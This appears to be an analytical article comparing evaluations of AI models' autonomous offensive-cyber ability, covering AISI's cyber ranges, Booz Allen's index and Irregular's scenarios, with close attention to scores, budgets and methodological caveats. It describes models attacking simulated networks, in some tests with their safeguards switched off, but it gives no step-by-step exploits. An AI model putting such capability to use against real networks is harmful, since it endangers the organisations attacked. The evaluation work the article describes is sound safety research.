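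A range score therefore measures a model, a scaffold and a budget together. To learn whether models are improving, evaluators need to hold the scaffold and budget fixed, as Anthropic did when it ran Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 with the same tools. But a test with ordinary tools may greatly underestimate how much harm a model could do, because an attacker can choose whatever scaffold works best. Reporting scores for both a fixed scaffold and the best available one would be better than reporting either alone, though it roughly doubles the cost.

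Token budgets also differ widely. The largest run with the Carnegie Mellon support layer used about 5.8 million tokens, while UK AISI allowed up to 100 million. AISI found that models kept getting further as their budgets grew, and expected more computing power to help even Claude Mythos Preview, which had failed to finish one of AISI's ranges. A larger budget might not have helped Sonnet 4 much, though, since it came out before models began to make good use of large budgets.

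### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the real unit of risk is the whole system, meaning the model, its scaffold, its tools and its freedom to act. Booz Allen Hamilton is a consulting firm that sells cyber and AI services to the US government. The report also urges the United States to speed up its use of AI agents for both attack and defence, which could bring the firm more business. This commercial interest is a reason to read the report's dramatic conclusions with care, although it does not make the measurements wrong.

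Booz Allen set up 18 American and Chinese models as autonomous attackers on a simulated Windows business network. It scored them on seven stages:

1. gathering information about the target
2. gaining first access
3. establishing a stable foothold
4. obtaining login credentials
5. gaining higher privileges
6. moving between machines
7. reaching the objective, usually control of the whole network

It tested each model with and without credentials, and based the scores on network records instead of the models' own claims. The Cyber Weapon Index averages this score with a second one for finding flaws in software without its source code. In the first edition, Claude Mythos led with 86 for the attack stages and 74 for finding flaws, for an index of 80.

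The average hides the difference between finding flaws and carrying out an intrusion, which ranges are supposed to reveal. A model that scores 90 on the first and 30 on the second gets the same index as one with the scores reversed. The index also ranks models by name, although the firm argues that risk depends on the whole system. The Haiku and Sonnet results from Carnegie Mellon suggest that a different scaffold could change the order.

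Booz Allen reported that 17 of the 18 models got into the network and four gained full control of it, yet only one could carry out the full attack. This puzzled Sanabria (2026), a security newsletter writer, who inferred from another chart in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* that a model gets full credit only if it reaches the objective reliably. Booz Allen updated the results less than a week later. By Sanabria's reading, the update made GPT-6 Astra the second model to qualify, while three others reached the objective only occasionally. One of the three was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

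Sanabria liked that the test was simple, because real attacks are usually simpler than CTF challenges and many victims run Windows networks of this kind. But he assumed that no security team or active defence had tried to stop the agents, and he warned that a good score does not mean a model can break into any company. He also regretted the lack of a cost figure, since even a five-figure sum per attack might deter criminals. The Carnegie Mellon runs cost far less than that, at no more than $15 each.

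## The Last Ones and Cooling Tower: step counts, budgets and ten attempts

AISI started with two ranges. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower simulates one on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. By the summer of 2026, AISI was supplying the range results in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports.

AISI usually runs each recent model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, so its scores are easier to compare with one another than OpenAI's are.

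### Thirty-two steps through a small company

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, which are separate parts of a network. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take full control of the network from there. OpenAI notes in its card for GPT-5.5 that the weaknesses along the way, such as out-of-date software, are common in real companies. The agent has to find these weaknesses and use them in the right order, but it doesn't have to discover anything new to security.

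The builders divided this attack into 32 steps, and AISI counts how many each run completes. No model had finished the range before April 2026, so a score based only on full completions would have been zero for every model. The step counts differed widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging 16 steps while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, levelled off early.

Step counts can also suggest why runs fail. If every run of a model stops at step 11, the model probably lacks something that step 12 requires. If its runs stop at steps 4, 11, 17 and 26, it can get past most of those points at least sometimes, so its problem looks more like inconsistency.

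It is only a hint, though. GLM-5.2, the downloadable Chinese model that Booz Allen also tested, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the record of steps can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a plan over a long attack.

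### How to read AISI's chart

AISI plots steps completed against tokens spent, with one line per model. The line shows the average number of steps that the model's runs had completed by each token count. One set of long runs therefore also shows roughly what a smaller budget would have produced, as long as the agent does not pace itself according to its limit.

The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the distance from 1 million to 10 million tokens is the same as the distance from 10 million to 100 million. This makes later steps appear to need fewer extra tokens than they do. For example, a model that averaged 8 steps at 1 million tokens, 15 at 10 million and 22 at 100 million would appear as a straight line, but the first seven extra steps would take 9 million more tokens and the next seven would take another 90 million.

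The shaded band around each line stretches from the worst run to the best run at each budget. Unlike a margin of error, it can widen but never narrow as runs are added, and a single unusual run is enough to widen it. If its upper edge reaches 32, at least one run finished, but readers need the number of full completions to tell whether one run finished or six did.

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, horizontal lines mark nine larger stages, from M1, the first survey of the network, to M9, full takeover. The lines show which part of the attack a model has reached, which is hard to tell from a step number such as 16 alone.

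The number of runs behind a line can also change partway along. In the April 2026 chart, AISI had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, it had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from ten runs to five at 10 million tokens, and Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had no runs beyond it. AISI drew a vertical line at 10 million tokens to warn readers of the change. If an older model's line bends just after that point, the cause may be the smaller sample rather than the model's behaviour.

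### The first full completions

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported in April 2026 that the model finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

Mythos Preview's three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Most of the six-step gap between the two models' averages therefore comes from the three finished runs. When Mythos Preview failed, it typically got only a little further than Opus 4.6. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos Preview, because it leaves out that model's three best runs and keeps all of Opus 4.6's.

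In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, although ten runs per checkpoint are too few to show how much of the improvement was luck. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's partners had also received the newer checkpoint, so they may have been using a stronger model than the one AISI described in April. Scores should therefore be reported with the checkpoint as well as the model's name.

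The table shows the main published results. Every model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Full completions | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1, 2 or 3, depending on the report | about 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | no figure in the text |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 11 |
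| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |

The safeguard settings behind these scores are only partly public. OpenAI says AISI had access to the launch version of GPT-5.5 and to another version that refused fewer cyber requests. AISI's April post on Mythos Preview gives no safeguard setting.

### Three scores for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, but published sources give three different counts of its successful attempts. OpenAI's card, published in April 2026, gives 1 of 10. AISI announced 2 of 10 at the end of that month, as reported by Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder. AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 and does not explain the change.

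Scores on the isolated tasks may help explain the first change. OpenAI's card gives GPT-5.5 an average of 66.7 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks, while AISI's announcement gives 71.4 per cent. GPT-5.4 has 52.4 per cent in both, so the tasks and the scoring rule probably stayed the same. Most likely OpenAI published its card before AISI had finished testing, or AISI went on to test a later version.

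The best lead on the change from two to three is that the 3 of 10 may belong to a different version of the model. The Decoder, describing the chart in AISI's May post, calls OpenAI's line "GPT-5.5-Cyber", and OpenAI was discussing early access to a version of that name with the EU. But AISI's own text just calls it GPT-5.5, so this remains a guess.

Chance could also explain all three scores if AISI ran ten new attempts each time. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would complete one, two or three of ten attempts about 77 per cent of the time. If AISI instead rescored the same ten attempts, the grading must have changed.

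Whatever the reason, the scores support only the conclusion that GPT-5.5 finishes the range occasionally. They don't establish whether it matched the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, because the May figure would make the two models equal and the April card would put GPT-5.5 well behind.

### Open-weight models catch up partway

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can't withdraw the model later or stop users from removing its safeguards, so AISI tracks how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

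On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the strongest models even then. AISI measured a smaller gap on its isolated tasks, and it trusts that estimate more because it has many such tasks and few ranges. AISI did little to tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

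Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went further in July. NIST reported that it finished the range in 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The testers had switched off the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has now completed The Last Ones once, but most of its runs looked like those of a model that never had. Excluding the success, it reached about step 15 on average, close to the 16 steps that Opus 4.6 averaged in April.

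On ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser flaws that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 never built an exploit that let it run its own code on the target. The strongest models did so for about 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 still finished The Last Ones once, so the range apparently doesn't require exploits of that difficulty.

NIST adds that four publicly released closed models, which it does not name, had already finished The Last Ones, and that the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. It reports that the most capable American models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average.

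### What 100 million tokens buy

The agent probably uses most of a 100-million-token budget to reread the record of its own run. A run of that length cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI, so ten runs cost about $850. AISI estimates $46 per run for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, though it used other providers and actual costs may vary.

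AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped its runs at 10 million tokens, as it did for some older models, every model would have scored zero full completions, and that measure would not have distinguished Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6.

The 30 million figure fits a pattern that AISI found in shorter tasks. In both its isolated cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, the tokens an agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0:

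tokens needed ∝ (human time)^0.7 to (human time)^1.0

By this rule, a 20-hour task needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI estimates that a one-hour task takes millions of tokens, so a 20-hour range should take tens of millions. This is a rough check, because individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and the 20 hours is also an estimate.

Evaluators can use a budget of 100 million tokens for one long run or divide it into ten runs of 10 million each. Several short runs are often better when an agent tends to make an early mistake and never recover, because each run is a fresh start. On The Last Ones, however, short runs couldn't complete the full attack, because even a perfect start would leave too few tokens for the remaining steps. Evaluators could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help little if the model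 kept stopping partway.

When a model's score is still rising as the budget grows, as Mythos Preview's is, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on what the model could do. AISI is right that a larger budget could raise the score, but a score from ten runs can still be too high by chance.

Extra tokens do help less as the budget grows. On isolated tasks, AISI and Irregular found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If ranges behave the same way, going from 100 million to 200 million tokens would help about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million did, but would take twice as many extra tokens. They also measured cost per success, the total spent on all runs divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first because a larger budget lets more runs finish. Later it rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs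 in which the agent has already made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve.

Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so the choice of budget can change which model looks best. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones on slightly fewer tokens than any other model in AISI's comparison. If every run had stopped at that token count, it would have ranked narrowly first. With the full budget, it finished five steps behind Opus 4.6 and far behind the leaders.

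AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that is still informative by checking whether a model has stopped making progress. This would help interpret results like GLM-5.2's, because a model that stalls at step 11 with most of its budget left has probably reached its limit in that set-up, whereas one still advancing when the tokens run out has not.

### Cooling Tower and the trouble with labels

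The Decoder reports that Cooling Tower has seven steps and that its target is an industrial control system. The agent first has to cross an ordinary office network to reach it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office part of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. GPT-5.5 failed in the office part too, so neither result is much evidence of how the models would have handled the industrial equipment.

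This detail is easily lost when others repeat the result. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 says the model could not solve a range "simulating an industrial control system" but does not mention where it stopped. Someone who read only the card could reasonably take this as evidence that industrial sites were safer from the model than company offices.

In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. These successes are much better evidence about industrial systems than the earlier failures, because the agent had to get through both parts. However, the runs tested only one simulated plant, with weaknesses that AISI put there.

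The seven failures are harder to interpret because AISI's post does not say whether those runs ended in the office network or beyond it. If they all ended in the office network, the checkpoint got through the industrial part every time it reached it. If they all ended beyond it, the industrial part was by far the harder one. The score of 3 out of 10 is consistent with both. AISI could separate the two parts by reporting a score for each, or by starting some runs at the edge of the industrial system, so that an agent that struggles with office machines would still be tested on the industrial part.

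Cooling Tower also shows that step counts can't be compared across ranges. It has fewer than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, but the same checkpoint finished it half as often. Builders decide how finely to divide an attack, so a single step in one range may involve as much work as several in another.

### Access already gained, and nobody watching

Both ranges start after the attacker has gained access, so they don't test whether the model could break in, which a real intruder has to do first. A company that prevents the break-in never faces the later steps. AISI also explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, so the results show what the model could do when instructed, but not whether it would attack unprompted.

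The networks have no active defence, and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off an alert. This probably inflates results most at large budgets, because an agent that spends 30 million tokens or more can try many things. On a monitored network, a bigger budget might help much less, or even hurt if the agent uses it to keep making easily detected attempts.

The Last Ones also contains a route to success that its builders planted for the agent to find. NIST lists this among the differences from real networks, where such a route may not exist.

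Given these limits, AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. Three successes are enough to support that conclusion, since it is only about whether the model can do it. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI also predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. The Last Ones is close to that point, as the leading models now average 28.5 of its 32 steps. AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted attack route.

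## Irregular's CyScenarioBench: the same models on single tasks and on full scenarios

When GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long attack. One way to investigate is to test the same model on single skills and on whole attacks. Irregular does this with its atomic challenges, which are isolated tasks, and its CyScenarioBench scenarios, which are attacks with many dependent steps.

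Irregular added the scenarios as its isolated tasks neared saturation. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models scored close to zero on the hard isolated tasks until mid-2025 and about 60 per cent by late autumn. Scaffolds also changed over that period, so better models explain only part of the rise. At first, no model Irregular tested could solve any of the scenarios, according to its *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*.

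### From a real incident to a new network

To build a scenario, Irregular studies a real cyber incident and works out what the attackers decided and what limited their choices. It then draws an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching below. Each point on the tree lists the skills the step needs and the conditions that must already hold. Finally, Irregular builds a new environment in which an agent faces the same kinds of decisions.

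A tree for the bakery would have the Christmas cake recipe at the top. To reach it, the agent needs control of the office computer that connects to the kitchen. It might gain control by using the manager's password or by exploiting a flaw in the computer's software. The tree records that the first route is open only if the agent has found the password. Evaluators can then check whether the agent chose a route that was open to it, as well as whether it reached the recipe.

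Irregular can test a single step of a tree, one branch, or the whole tree with several routes and obstacles. Its published results don't include separate counts of single-branch and whole-tree scenarios, although whole-tree scenarios should be much harder.

Irregular builds the layouts and restrictions of its new environments from scratch instead of reusing published CTF challenges. This is meant to prevent contamination, which happens when a model has already seen a test or its solution in training. A model may still know the original incident well, but that knowledge should help less on an unfamiliar network.

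Some scenarios include simulated employees, who vary in how suspicious they are, or recordings of meetings that contain useful information. Irregular says its environments also have monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, which OpenAI's and AISI's early ranges mostly lacked. It doesn't say how many scenarios have these tools or how strongly they respond.

### How runs fail

Irregular records several kinds of failure during a run. It names them without defining them closely, so the bakery examples here are only illustrations.

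- *Context drift* means that the agent loses track of its goal or of what it has learned. It might discover which office computer connects to the kitchen, then spend its next hundred commands searching the others. This shows whether an agent can hold on to a plan as the record of its run grows.
- *Incorrect branching choices* are poor decisions between routes. The agent might attack the stock-keeping machine when it already has the password it needs for the kitchen. This shows whether it uses what it knows to decide what to do next.
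- *Dead-end planning* means following a plan that cannot succeed. The agent might keep searching the kitchen computers after reading that the owner stores all the recipes privately. This shows whether it can recognise a failed plan and replace it.
- *Inadequate troubleshooting* means that the agent cannot repair an error in a sensible step, such as a command that fails because of a wrong file name. This shows whether it can recover from a setback, but it is the weakest evidence of bad planning, because an agent with a good plan may simply lack the technical knowledge to fix the error.

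Irregular also counts how often an agent attempts something impossible, such as opening a file on a machine it never reached. Another measure compares the agent's choices with the best available ones, which is harder to do fairly because the builders of a range don't always know every route through it, as OpenAI found with its own.

These records could help explain why a model fails, but Irregular has not published how often each failure occurs for any model, and it says its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long run are still coarse. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex says only in general terms that the model knew the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt when something went wrong. Irregular added that other scaffolds might be needed to find the model's upper limit. The Carnegie Mellon results are a good reason to take that caveat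 seriously.

### Scores on both sets of tests

The atomic challenges come in three groups. The first is called Network Attack Simulation, but it consists of isolated tasks, such as mapping a network, rather than full attacks. The second covers finding and exploiting flaws, and the third covers evasion, or avoiding detection by security tools.

In the table, the first four scores are average success rates. A scenario counts as solved if at least one run succeeded.

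| Model | Network tasks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion | Scenario average | Scenarios solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0% | none |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% | 11% | 5 of 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 26% | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later report | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% | 6 of 10 |
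| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% | 9 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 88 per cent of its runs on network tasks but only 11 per cent of its scenario runs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in all of its network task runs but only about 59 per cent of its scenario runs. The scenarios also distinguish the newest models much better. Astra beat Sol by 32 percentage points on the scenarios but by only 6 on the network tasks, where Astra had the maximum score.

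The gap between the two suites does not by itself prove that planning is a separate ability, because scenarios may also require evasion, and models have hardly improved at evasion since GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges, whereas GPT-5.5 and Sol had each solved all 22 at least once. Astra had perfect scores in the other two groups, so the two challenges it never solved must have been evasion tasks.

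The test conditions are only partly public. OpenAI says that Irregular tested a nearly final version of GPT-5.4 Thinking at the highest effort setting, with up to 1,000 turns per challenge. The scaffold compacted the context after every 100,000 tokens. Irregular tested Sol without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in the released product. The published accounts give neither a turn limit nor a safeguard setting for Astra.

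### More scenarios solved, and more often

A model's scenario average depends on how many scenarios it can solve at all and how often it succeeds on those. Assuming every scenario had the same number of runs, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in about 24 per cent of its runs on the five scenarios it solved, GPT-5.5 in about 41 per cent on its seven, and Astra in about 66 per cent on its nine.

Astra solved 50 per cent more scenarios than Sol did in its later results, and its success rate on the scenarios it could solve was also about 50 per cent higher. The two improvements contributed about equally to the rise from 27 to 59 per cent. But Astra still failed about a third of its runs on scenarios it could solve, which would be a serious weakness against active defence.

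OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5's cost per success on the scenarios was 2.7 times lower than GPT-5.4's. The saving probably came from fewer failures rather than cheaper runs, since GPT-5.5's success rate was nearly three times as high. Irregular estimates that across all its tests, Astra then cut the cost per success to about a third of Sol's, if both models cost the same per token.

Neither Irregular nor OpenAI says how many runs each scenario had, but if Irregular ran all eleven scenarios equally often, Sol's average of 28 per cent implies at least eight runs on each. Seven runs on each would make 77 in total, and no whole number of successes out of 77 rounds to 28 per cent. The same is true for any smaller number of runs per scenario. Both nine and ten runs per scenario would fit every average in the table.

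With so few runs, the number of solved scenarios depends partly on luck. OpenAI says that Sol solved one scenario that GPT-5.5 had not. Both models solved seven, so Sol must also have failed one that GPT-5.5 had solved. That failure could be due to chance rather than a lost skill, since a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent on a scenario has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten runs.

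### Why Sol has two sets of scores

Irregular first reported that Sol averaged 28 per cent and solved 7 of 11 scenarios. A few months later, when it compared Sol with Astra, it reported 27 per cent and 6 of 10 for Sol. Neither Irregular nor OpenAI explains why the later results cover one scenario fewer.

If Irregular removed a scenario and kept Sol's other results, the scenario must have been one that Sol had solved in roughly four runs out of ten. That would explain both changes, but not why Sol's average on the atomic challenges fell in every group when there were still 22 challenges. Irregular may have run Sol again, changed the scaffold or graded the results differently.

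Other scores have changed too. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking gives that model a scenario average of 11 per cent, but the GPT-5.5 card, published the next month, gives the same model 9 per cent. A change this small matters little when the gap between models is 32 points, but it does matter for GPT-5.5 and Sol, which were only two or three points apart. Irregular described Sol as slightly stronger overall, but the two models are too close to rank on the scenarios alone.

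### GLM-5.2 on tasks and scenarios

GLM-5.2 didn't solve any scenarios when Irregular ran it on the company's own computers. It often completed the first survey of a network or an early break-in but then failed to build on that progress, much as it had on The Last Ones. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that the model's technical depth on isolated tasks is close to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concludes that the main gap is in sustaining long chains of dependent steps.

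This would help answer the question AISI left open, but the published evidence is limited. Irregular describes three atomic challenges that GLM-5.2 solved but gives no average success rate for any group. It also says GLM-5.2 was less reliable than the other three models, and unreliability on single steps could alone make a long attack fail. GPT-5.2 had solved only one scenario in OpenAI's earlier account, so its lead over GLM-5.2 on this suite may be small.

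### FrontierCyber: real software with no planted flaw

Irregular designed the environments for both the atomic challenges and the scenarios. Its newest suite, FrontierCyber, instead uses real phones, databases and other products, with no planted flaws. The agent gets a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, and has to find its own way in. Most of these challenges involve one device or program, so FrontierCyber is not a cyber range, although the agent still has to decide where to look and may have to combine several flaws.

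Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven challenges at the top difficulty level, Elite. Since nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be and revise its estimates after the runs. The predictions matched Sol's results poorly, as Sol solved 17 per cent of the Hard challenges and 14 per cent of the Easy ones.

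Results from different dates are not comparable, because companies fix flaws and newly published flaws make some challenges easier. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10 per cent) in its first test and 15 per cent in the later one. Irregular therefore recommends comparing models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time, as it did with Astra and Sol.

### What outsiders cannot check

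Irregular keeps its scenarios private and shares only overall findings. This is a reasonable way to prevent contamination, but outsiders cannot judge how closely the scenarios follow real incidents or whether an agent could reach the goal by a shortcut. They also cannot tell which scenarios Astra failed, or whether a run failed because of bad planning, a missing skill or a fault in the test environment. Irregular says it tested Astra without public internet access, but OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration in some of Irregular's CTF-style tests let models reach the internet.

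Irregular could publish more without revealing the scenarios. It could list the number of runs and the success rate for each scenario, with numbers in place of names. Readers could then see whether Astra's 59 per cent comes from moderate success on many scenarios or near-perfect success on a few. Irregular has said it plans to publish one atomic challenge in full as an example. It could also publish the scenario it dropped, if that scenario is no longer in use.

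The scores also don't measure how much a model helps a person with little hacking skill, although Irregular designed the scenarios to study this. The published scores come from models working alone, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes that model's results as a measure of assisted reasoning, not of success in real attacks. An experiment comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't would measure assistance much more directly.

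Irregular works closely with the companies whose models it tests. It calls OpenAI and Anthropic partners, and OpenAI publishes its findings in safety reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that also tests AI models, disclosed that it tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to review and approve its post. Irregular's posts on OpenAI's models don't say whether similar terms applied. Any influence could push the scores either way, because a developer might want a high score to advertise a model's ability or a low one to reassure governments.

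AISI's ranges offer a partial outside check, although The Decoder reports that Irregular helped build AISI's advanced isolated tasks. GPT-5.5 and Sol scored almost the same on Irregular's scenarios, averaging 26 and 28 per cent, but Sol finished AISI's The Last Ones in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Chance could explain part of this discrepancy. Sol may also have improved at something that helps in The Last Ones but not in Irregular's scenarios, though nobody outside Irregular can compare the two tests closely enough to find out.

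## Zero Energy: a hardened range with no planted route

The Last Ones has a route to the objective that its builders planted for agents to find. A company that takes security seriously tries not to leave such a route. To test models against that kind of company's network, AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, without planting one.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the objective in every run that finished. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

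### A research company with three domains

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. SpecterOps, an American security firm that specialises in mapping intruders' possible routes through a network, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture.

The network has three domains, one for ordinary business, one for managing the company's systems and one for research. Each domain is a separate group of accounts and machines with its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over the business domain should gain no control over the research domain. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists some of the other protections. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine, the computers sign or encrypt the traffic between them,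 and security software on the machines (endpoint protection) blocks suspicious activity automatically.

The agent starts on a machine with network access but no login for any domain. Its objective is to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research domain, which it proves by producing a secret that belongs to the domain's main administrator account. AISI gave the agents only this objective.

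According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, the network went through threat modelling and a security design review before the tests. In threat modelling, defenders list the attacks they expect and check that something stops each one. These checks make an obvious route unlikely, but they can't prove that no route exists, which is also true of security reviews at real companies.

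SpecterOps, one of the range's builders, has ties to OpenAI, which developed all three models that AISI tested. It signed OpenAI's call for collective cyber defence in August, as Frank (2026) explains in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*. On 5 November, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would offer its customers OpenAI's tools for authorised security testing. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra five days later. AISI ran the tests itself, so these ties are no reason to reject the results, but SpecterOps stands to gain if OpenAI's models look like strong attackers.

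### What changes without a planted route

The builders of an ordinary range know at least one complete way through it. On the site that carries Frank's post, SpecterOps advertises its commercial AI ranges as a way to check models against "known completion paths". The bakery's builders designed its network so that only one kitchen computer can reach the owner's machines, which lets them make control of that computer the fifth milestone.

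Suppose they instead secured the bakery as well as they could and left no known way in. They could still name the recipe as the objective but could no longer list the steps to it. A successful agent might go through the kitchen computer, find a way around it or do something nobody had considered.

On a range with no planted route, success has to mean reaching the final objective, so the score is less informative when models fail. On The Last Ones, by contrast, the step count separates Claude Opus 4.6 from GLM-5.2, although neither model ever finished. Without a planted route, builders can still record rough signs of progress, such as whether an agent got into a particular domain, but they can't tell how much work remains after that.

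Nobody can know the difficulty in advance either, as Irregular found with FrontierCyber. AISI could estimate that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones because it knew what the expert would have to do. Finding a route through Zero Energy might have taken a day or a month, or there might have been no route to find. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but says it can't put a precise number on the difference.

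If every model had failed on Zero Energy, AISI could not have told whether the range was very hard or impossible. A single success would have been enough to show that it had a solution, and two models succeeded. Sol's failures are therefore easier to interpret, because an impossible range cannot explain them.

Runs are also harder to audit without a planted route. When builders have planted one, they can compare an agent's log with it and look closely at anything unexpected. Zero Energy has no planted route to compare with, so AISI has to judge whether an agent defeated the network's security or exploited a fault in the test. The difference isn't always clear, because real companies also misconfigure their networks.

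The number of successes also does not show how many routes the agents found. If every successful run exploited the same weakness, one fix might have stopped them all, whereas several independent routes would suggest a much deeper problem with the design. AISI refers to "attack paths" in the plural, but that might only mean that the two successful models took different paths.

### Every finished run succeeded

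AISI tested three models, released between July and November 2026, and switched off the cyber safeguards of all three. The GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place over four days, starting on 10 November, and used a version that OpenAI had not yet released.

| Model | Full completions | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
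| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no successes | no successes |

An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Excluding that run is fair if the fault had nothing to do with the agent's actions, and Thesis9 describes it as unrelated. Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate to 92 per cent, which would hardly change the result. Even 12 successes out of 12 wouldn't rule out an occasional failure.

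AISI says in its summary that Sol did not solve the range in any attempt, but does not say how many attempts Sol made. If Sol also had 12 runs and a true success rate of 10 per cent, it would fail all of them about 28 per cent of the time. Sol might therefore still be able to solve the range occasionally. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Still, the gap between Sol and the two Astra models is much too large to be luck. It is also wider than on Irregular's scenarios, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded about twice as often as Sol. Part of the reason may be that partial progress earns no credit on Zero Energy, so Sol could have come close to the objective in every run and still scored zero.

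Success rates on Zero Energy have so far been either 0 or 100 per cent. Both Astra models scored 100 per cent the first time the range was used, so AISI can distinguish them only by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, was 2.8 times as fast and cost about 60 per cent less per success.

### What a success cost

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. That would fit within AISI's usual budget for The Last Ones, so the range did not require an unusually large token budget even though it had no planted route.

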